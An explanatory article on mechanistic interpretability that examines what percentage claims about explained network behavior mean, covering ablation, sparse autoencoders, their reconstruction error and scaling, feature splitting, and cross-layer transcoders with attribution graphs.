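# Measuring how much of a neural network's behavior a small set of mechanisms explains

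## What it means to explain a share of a network's behavior

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the steps the finished network carries out, and for a large network nobody can list them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field as the study of how a model computes its output, whereas ordinary testing looks only at which outputs come from which inputs.

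Researchers in this field often report their findings as percentages. For example, they might find that a few parts account for most of a behavior, or that a dictionary of learned features captures nearly all of a layer's activity. Comparing two such findings requires knowing what each percentage is a share of, and researchers use at least four different denominators.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then modifies the vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. A final step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

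*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream. The stream at each token position starts as the token's embedding, and each attention head and MLP block adds its output to it. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. In a transformer with no layers, the embedding goes straight to the output, so the model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

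Attention heads move information from one position to another. In the sequence A B C A B, the natural continuation is C. In a small two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a head that copies each token's identity one position to the right, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer (an "induction head") locates that information and raises the probability of C.

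MLP blocks work on each position separately. They expand that position's vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinear function and project the result back into the residual stream. Researchers often associate them with stored facts. At the word "Paris", for example, an MLP block may add information about the city that isn't in the sentence. MLP blocks have also proved harder to interpret than attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they analyzed.

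The residual stream is a sum, so it is easy to describe one part's share of it, or to subtract that part and run the network without it. But the parts' effects on behavior don't necessarily add up, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the stream. Removing two heads together can do more or less damage than the total from removing each one separately.

### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

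A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one property of the input. The usual example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had its own direction. Sometimes a single neuron represents such a property. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle.

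Other neurons match no single property. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that they make a simple description difficult, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, there are 25 connections to disentangle. They proposed that these neurons result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. They had found a clean car detector in one layer that feeds into neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

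In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) place three colors in a plane at equal angles, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red made of one third red sits at (1/3, 0). A salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue sits at the same point, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. The two colors are therefore indistinguishable. If each color may use at most two of the three ingredients, every point in the plane represents exactly one mixture, and two dimensions are enough for three features. This restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three ingredients.

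Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, the networks stored additional ones, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. If the hypothesis is correct, researchers can't estimate the number of features by counting neurons, or say directly what fraction of a model's features a method has found.

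A circuit is a subgraph of the network, meaning some of its parts and the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a given behavior. In the best-known example, the model completes a sentence in which Matthew and Robert have fun at school and Robert then gives a ring to someone. The model should continue with "Matthew". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) summarizes the circuit that earlier researchers found for this task. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Their output causes "inhibition heads" to add a signal that steers "mover heads" away from the repeated name, so the mover heads copy the other name to the output.

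Evidence for a circuit usually comes from ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its activity and seeing what changes. The result depends on the replacement. A researcher testing one of the mover heads can set its output to zero, substitute its average over many sentences (mean ablation), or insert the output it produced on a sentence with other names (resample ablation). Zero is the simplest option, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is an arbitrary value to the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. An average over similar sentences preserves what they have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes only the information about which name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions.

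Even a well-chosen ablation measures how the whole system reacts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover from the deficit caused by permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by amounts that vary across inputs. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the head contributed little.

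### The hope and its pessimistic alternative

Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called universality. They labeled all three claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, a few low-level features that recurred in several vision models. They imagined that a "periodic table of visual features" could be valid for every model if universality held in its strongest form, but if it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

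They also conceded that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model's behavior as a whole. They answered that, with enough effort, one might break statements about the whole down into statements about circuits. Studying a single circuit doesn't show that this is possible. The circuits together must account for most of what the model does, and they must be few enough or similar enough that the collection is easier to understand than the network.

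Merullo and colleagues found that two different tasks shared most of their important attention heads, and suggested that "a relatively small number of interpretable task-general algorithmic building blocks" might explain the behavior of language models. They also described the most pessimistic case, in which a model handles every task differently and someone with a circuit for each task would be no better off than with the full model.

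Suppose a model with a few hundred heads performs 1,000 tasks, each with a circuit of 20 heads. If the same 50 heads supply all the circuits and each has one describable role, a full account needs 50 descriptions and a list of which heads each task uses. If every head does something different in every task, the account needs 20,000 descriptions. The circuits overlap heavily in both cases because the model has so few heads relative to the number of tasks. Shared heads therefore support the hopeful view only if they also keep the same roles across tasks.

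### Four meanings of "how much"

Explained variance measures how well a method rebuilds a layer's activity from a smaller set of parts. It equals one minus the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the total variance of the activity, so a score of 0.9 means the reconstruction misses a tenth of the variance. Each direction counts in proportion to how much it varies, whether or not any later layer depends on it. Hu and colleagues warn about this problem, noting that an observer can often decode a property from a network's activity even when the property plays no part in producing the behavior.

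Performance retained is about outputs. For a reconstruction, Barez and colleagues define loss recovery, where loss is the model's prediction error:

(loss with the reconstruction − loss with the part ablated) ÷ (original loss − loss with the part ablated)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5, and setting the layer to zero raises the loss to 8.0. The reconstruction then recovers 90% of the loss increase caused by zeroing the layer. If mean ablation raises the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction recovers 50% of that increase. For circuits, the corresponding figure is usually the performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, divided by the full model's performance. Performance is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a circuit that gives the right answer where the full model gives a wrong one scores higher but describes the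 model less well.

A third denominator is the set of inputs or behaviors. Barez and colleagues define behavioral coverage as the fraction of test inputs on which ablating the identified components changes the result by at least some threshold. The figure depends on the chosen threshold and, more seriously, on the chosen test inputs.

Finally, one can ask how much of the computation the explanation describes, counted in parameters, heads or connections. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) separates structural coverage, where every part has an explanation, from compositional coverage, where every combination of parts has one, and argues that neither is sufficient alone. Explaining each head in the Matthew circuit individually would give full structural coverage of that circuit, but it would not explain the answer "Matthew" without an account of how the inhibition heads act on the mover heads.

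These quantities can differ for the same explanation. For example, a network with ten attention heads might label sentences as questions or statements. The test set has 50 statements, 40 questions that open with a question word ("Who left") and 10 that open with a verb ("Is it raining"). Head 1 detects an opening question word, and the other nine heads jointly detect questions that open with a verb. The full network labels all 100 sentences correctly. Holding a head at its average output makes the network behave as if that head had detected nothing, and the network outputs "statement" when no head detects anything. In the layer under study, sentence length accounts for 90% of the variance but has no effect on the label. The question-word signal accounts for 8% and the opening-verb signal for 2%, and all three lie in perpendicular directions.

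Now take the explanation "head 1 looks for a question word" and hold everything else at its average.

| Quantity | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations | 8% | Only the question-word signal survives |
| Performance retained | 90% | 90 of 100 labels are still correct |
| Inputs covered | 40% | Ablating head 1 changes 40 labels |
| Computation described | 10% | One head of ten |

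Head 1 doesn't account for all of the 90%, because the network would still label the 50 statements correctly with all ten heads at their averages. Measured from that baseline, head 1 recovers 40 of the 50 lost answers, or 80%. An explanation that reproduced only sentence length would reverse the order of the scores, explaining 90% of the variance and recovering none of the lost answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing both representation and behavior for this reason, and adds that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter on rare inputs. In the invented network, those inputs are the ten questions that open with a verb.

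### Three choices behind any figure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives such scores a common form. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used in the network's place to answer questions about it. Any score depends on the choice of questions, which surrogates are allowed, and how one measures the mismatch between the surrogate's answers and the network's. A good explanation has low risk, meaning a small average mismatch over all the questions.

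The faithfulness of a circuit fits this form. The allowed explanations are subgraphs, the questions concern the model's output when everything outside the subgraph is ablated, and the mismatch is commonly the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Explained variance also fits, where the thing to predict is the layer's activity and the mismatch is squared error.

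Each choice can change the score for the question-labeling network. Head 1 alone reaches 100% if the test set leaves out the ten questions that open with a verb. If the test set stays whole but each explanation must consist of a single head, no search can find an explanation that gets more than 90 labels right. *Dead Salmons* calls the mismatch left by the best allowed explanation the residual risk. A high residual risk means that the class of explanations is inadequate for the questions. Widening the class creates another problem, because if explanations can include all ten heads, the perfect explanation contains every head in the network.

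The share explained also depends on how we measure mismatch. Suppose the full network gives "question" a probability of 99% for "Who left", and head 1 alone gives it 60%. Both favor the same label, so counting correct labels shows no difference. The KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.46, and it would be zero if they were identical.

*Dead Salmons* says that the right set of choices depends on what the explanation is for, so it does not single out one set as correct. It acknowledges that researchers can still pick the set that favors their preferred explanation. But it says they must report their choices, so that a reader who sees the 100% score for head 1 can also see that the test included no questions that began with a verb.

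## Replacing internal activity with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates the activations of one layer of another network by adding together a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, is a learned direction in the layer's activity, and researchers hope that latents match features the model uses. If they do, the SAE turns a vector of several thousand numbers into a short list of features such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "tourist attraction". Researchers have measured how much of its behavior the model keeps when the SAE's output replaces the layer's activations, and the results depend heavily on the measure.

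### Training an SAE

Training starts with a large collection of activation vectors, for example the residual stream halfway through a language model at billions of tokens. For each vector x, an encoder computes one number per latent:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its number and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and σ is a rule that sets most entries of f(x) to zero. The training procedure minimizes

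‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

where the left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, S is a penalty on activity among the latents, and λ sets how much reconstruction error a given amount of sparsity is worth.

Researchers use several sparsity rules. Early SAEs set negative entries to zero (a function called ReLU) and penalized the sum of the rest, which also makes every active entry too small. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest entries, a rule they call TopK. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes anything below it, and penalized the number of active latents.

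An SAE can make errors even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose that, for the three colors in a plane from the discussion of superposition, training has found latents for red, green and blue that point in their true directions, and the encoder measures how far x extends along each. For pure red at (1, 0), the encoder gets 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0). Yellow, made of full red and full green, sits at (1/2, √3/2). The encoder gets 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so the decoder returns (1/4, √3/4), which is yellow at half strength. The red and green readings are too low because the two directions point partly away from each other.

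In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. But about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, partly by training dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

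### Splicing the SAE into the model

To test an SAE on behavior, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂ at each token, and let the later layers continue. Any information the reconstruction missed is unavailable to those layers. This gives the two scores defined earlier, explained variance for the activity and loss recovery (also called "loss recovered") for the predictions. Researchers usually measure the ablated loss by setting the layer's activity to zero.

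Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), the spliced model has a loss of 3.2, and the ablated model has a loss of 10.0. The SAE then recovers 6.8 of the 7.0 nats that ablation adds, or 97%. The percentage is this high because the baseline is so bad. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed, and a model guessing uniformly among 22,000 tokens would also have a loss of 10. As Gao and colleagues point out, even a reconstruction that explains the behavior very poorly can score well against this baseline.

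Loss recovered isn't strictly a share, because it can exceed 1. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a score of 1.03 for an SAE with 64 active latents, because the spliced model predicted text slightly better than the original did. A surrogate that improves on the model has departed from the model's behavior, but it scores higher than one that reproduces that behavior exactly.

The measure also stops distinguishing between SAEs near the top of its range. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B recovered 99.5% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 99.7% after training on 500 million. These SAEs had roughly 1,700 and 1,900 active latents per token, and the model's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. A reconstruction that uses nearly as many numbers as the original can easily be accurate, so a coverage score is hard to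 interpret without the number of active latents.

### Pricing the loss in training compute

Another way to judge the missing 0.2 nats is by the training compute needed to gain them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found that loss in the Pythia family of language models fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083. On that curve, a model whose loss is 3.2 has about 46% as many parameters as one whose loss is 3.0. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. Using the SAE that recovered 97% of the loss therefore raises the loss as much as cutting training compute by more than half.

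Gao and colleagues proposed reporting this quantity for real SAEs. When they spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By the usual measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

That result is from 2024 and covers one layer of one model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall et al., 2025) reports the increase in loss directly, without converting it into compute. That conversion requires a scaling curve for each family of models, so the increase can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 result.

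*Gemma Scope 2* is also much broader, with SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. The widest SAEs have up to a million latents. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs were more faithful when they were wider or had more active latents. SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even though explained variance was about the same at all three locations. SAEs that explain the same share of variance can therefore preserve different amounts of the model's behavior. One likely reason is that the residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers, while a single block adds only one contribution. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice, although Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given fundamental SAE research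 a lower priority.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Explained variance can also make an SAE look better than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early layers produce them, and later attention heads attend to those positions largely regardless of what the text is about.

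If w is that direction's share of the variance, the total error splits into two pieces:

unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the term on the left is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside that direction. An SAE that misses a third of this remainder misses about 0.04% of the total variance, so it still explains about 99.96%.

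The size of this effect depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In the original Gemma Scope, in Llama Scope and in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2% to 5% larger than the reported error, with the GPT-2 figure measured after the normalization those SAEs use. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about 2.1 times as large. Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back when splicing. This reduced the damage to the model by up to 44%. Without the subtraction, their own SAEs, with 64 active latents, left 12% to 33% of the activity outside that direction unexplained, and subtracting lowered this error by only a few percent in most of the models.

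### What the reconstruction leaves out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that the error x − x̂ is partly predictable from x, rather than pure noise, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The researchers fitted a linear map from x to the SAE's error on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. The map predicted about half of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. A similar test predicted the error's squared length better; the paper summarizes the result as over 90%, with a range of 70% to 95%. Larger and smaller SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

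A missing feature would make the error linearly predictable in this way. If the dictionary has no latent for some direction, the error contains the full component of x in that direction, which is a linear function of x. The half-strength yellow is a different kind of error, because the SAE there reconstructs pure red and pure green exactly and the error is zero for both. A linear map that gives zero for red and green must also give zero for their sum, so it cannot predict the missing half of yellow.

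Engels and colleagues divide the unexplained variance into three parts:

- Nonlinear error is what remains after adding the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same.
- Absent features are the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues attribute it to features that the SAE has not yet learned.
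- Linear error is predictable from x but, according to a curve fitted to SAEs of different sizes, would persist even in a very large dictionary.

The boundary between absent features and linear error is the least certain because it depends on extending the fitted curve well beyond existing SAEs. The boundary around nonlinear error has more support. Engels and colleagues chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These modest differences suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than linear error.

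When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the model regained lost performance roughly in proportion to that error's size, perhaps slightly more for linear error. So researchers can't dismiss the persistent nonlinear error as activity that doesn't affect the model's output.

Weak encoders, as in the yellow example, account for little of the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower search to find better values for the latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear error barely changed. A linear map predicts the other half of the error, but it uses a dense grid of weights, so adding it to the SAE would raise the explained variance without identifying any new features.

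### Why the remainder shrinks slowly

Training a larger dictionary reduces reconstruction error but may not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error on GPT-4 as a function of the number of latents and the number active at once. With 128 active latents, the formula predicts that about 18% of the variance would remain unexplained however many latents were added. Making the dictionary ten times larger removes about 40% of the error above that floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied vectors that summarize whole texts and found slower progress, with a tenfold increase removing between 24% and 34% of the error.

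Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from unstructured noise or from structure that sparse dictionaries can't represent. Separately, progress above the floor is slow because most of what a network has learned is rarely useful.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues worked this out for language models themselves in their quantization model. It assumes that a network's abilities come in discrete units, or quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. Training learns the most frequently used ones first, and the frequency of the quantum at rank k is proportional to k^−(1+α). If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the inputs that use it, then the avoidable loss after learning n quanta is proportional to the total frequency of all the quanta beyond n. Adding up that tail gives

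avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

With α = 0.083, as in the Pythia models, ten times as many quanta remove only 17% of the avoidable loss.

The same arithmetic applies to explaining the network. Suppose a model has a million mechanisms and uses each in proportion to 1/rank, so it uses the hundredth most common one a hundredth as often as the most common. The top 1,000 then account for about 52% of all uses, the top 10,000 for 68%, and the top 100,000 for 84%. Covering another 16 percentage points requires describing ten times as many mechanisms. A researcher who described only the top 1,000 could truthfully claim to cover half of what the model does while omitting 99.9% of its mechanisms.

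These numbers are sensitive to how quickly the frequencies fall. To estimate this for a real model, Michaud, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those whose predictions depended on the parameters in similar ways. Group sizes fell with rank to the power of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the −1.083 that their theory predicts from the loss curve. SAE latents provide another rough estimate. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured how often the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs fire and found exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. Extending some of these rates to a million mechanisms gives very different coverage:

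| Exponent | Source | Uses covered by the top 1,000 | Uses covered by the top 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.74 | Firing rates of latents | 15% | 54% |
| −1 | The 1/rank example | 52% | 84% |
| −1.083 | Prediction from Pythia's loss curve | 66% | 91% |
| −1.24 | Sizes of the groups of tokens | 86% | 98% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether one exponent fits. The strongest evidence for quanta comes from an artificial task, in which Michaud, Liu and colleagues trained networks on 500 small puzzles of varying frequency. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which would mean that many quanta contribute to each prediction. Michaud, Liu and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that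 everything a model learns is discrete.

The evidence for a long tail is clearer for SAEs. If every feature needs one latent, the best dictionary of a given size contains the most common features, and the reconstruction error falls as a power law as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept occurs predicts how large a dictionary must be to include it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers could find latents for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain, and they explained about 15% to 20% more variance than comparable Gemma Scope SAEs. This fits with a narrower subject having fewer rare features that need latents, although the gain applies only to that subject.

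Michaud, Gorton and McGrath describe how larger dictionaries could do even worse than the long tail implies. The values of some features may lie on a curve, such as a circle, rather than along a line. An SAE can keep lowering its error on a circle by using more latents, each covering a shorter arc. If the circular feature is common enough, this lowers the total error more than learning a rare feature would. In one simulation, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

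They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let a curved feature vary in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also looked for clusters of nearly identical latents in a Gemma Scope SAE and found few.

### Feature splitting

Comparisons between SAEs of different sizes suggest that latents are not natural units, which undermines counting them against a model's features. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, while a larger SAE has separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none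 for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that category. A related problem is feature absorption, where a general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. For example, a punctuation latent might fire on every mark except commas because a separate comma latent fires on those instead.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough SAE would learn the one correct list of features. They required such a list to be unique, complete and made of units that can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents unlike anything in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, which showed that it had been missing information.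 Adding latents that resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information, so these had to replace their counterparts instead. Leask and colleagues went step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the new latents and swapping the similar ones, and both kinds of change lowered the error on average.

A larger dictionary therefore adds some new features, but some of its other latents are combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents needs two of them to describe a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". An SAE with nine latents can give each colored shape its own latent and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favors the SAE with nine latents, even though the network has six features and "blue square" adds no information.

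To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of the first. It broke many latents into interpretable pieces. The pieces of a latent for Einstein, for example, included ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. The pieces resembled latents from smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of SAE size is subjective, since a small SAE is incomplete and a large one contains latents that can be broken down further. They leave open whether a canonical list of features exists, but think training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to find it.

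Some of the splitting comes from dictionary learning rather than from the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues mathematically that dictionary learning must split hierarchical concepts as the dictionary grows, until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Splitting is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general concept of punctuation. Gao and colleagues note that, at the extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own entry. Such a lookup table would have 100% explained variance and the greatest possible sparsity.

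*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three small logic tasks and fitted SAEs from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. As the dictionary grew, the number of features leveled off with a suitable sparsity penalty but kept growing with a weak one. With a very strong penalty, the features disappeared. Researchers could recognize the suitable penalty because the tasks put a known limit on the number of meaningful features, but no such limit is known for a language model.

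Training can also discourage combined latents directly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty for latents that a second SAE can decompose. On Gemma 2 9B, a moderate penalty raised reconstruction error by 8.2%, so the simpler units captured the model's activity less accurately. More practically, Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. The choice can also be based on description length, the number of bits needed to state an explanation and its errors.

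## Running an explanation in place of the model

Splicing an SAE into a model tests whether the SAE's latents can represent a layer's activations, but not whether they explain how the model computed those activations. A stricter test uses the explanation to do part of the model's computation. Researchers have tried this with sparse networks that replace the MLP blocks, and with written descriptions that replace part of such a network.

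### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its latents stand in for a step of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

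ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a_i lists the activity of the latents that read at layer i, and W_i→ℓ contains the directions in which they write at layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Writing to many layers reduces the number of latents needed, because models often repeat or amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT needed Copenhagen latents only in layer 1.

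In what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model, the CLT supplies every MLP output and the attention heads run as usual. They tested it on an 18-layer research model. The largest CLT had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

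Half is still low for a CLT with such a small error at each layer. The errors compound because each layer of the replacement model works from a slightly wrong input and adds its own error. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million latents had a larger reconstruction error, 21.7%.

### Building a graph for one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model's errors on that prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP output and the CLT's estimate, and add that gap back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalize its activity. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the CLT is accurate, because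 even a CLT with no latents would achieve it, with the constants supplying every MLP output.

Freezing these quantities makes the input to each latent a simple sum, which an attribution graph displays. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from latent s to latent t has the value

(activity of s) × (effect of one unit of s on the input to t)

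where the effect travels through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a Texas latent has an activity of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" latent, the edge is worth 2. Adding up all the edges into a latent gives its total input, which its threshold then converts into activity.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They then manually group latents with similar roles.

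In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas latents activating Texas latents, which combined with "say a capital" latents to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the Texas step in the original model, the researchers suppressed its Texas latents and activated California latents found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

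Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provided "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgment about prompts they chose, so it doesn't show how often the graphs would provide insight on text in general.

### Scoring a graph

Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so an explanation that reaches one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues measure how often this happens. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

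B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Tracing influence backward from the output, every path eventually ends at a token of the prompt or at an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens, rather than errors, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

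Suppose a graph is a single chain of five links from a token to the output, and every node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error. The completeness score is 90%, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten links, completeness is still 90% and replacement falls to 35%.

Path length matters in real graphs too. On one prompt, the CLT and the per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 links with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Much of the CLT's advantage could therefore come from taking fewer steps rather than making smaller errors at each step.

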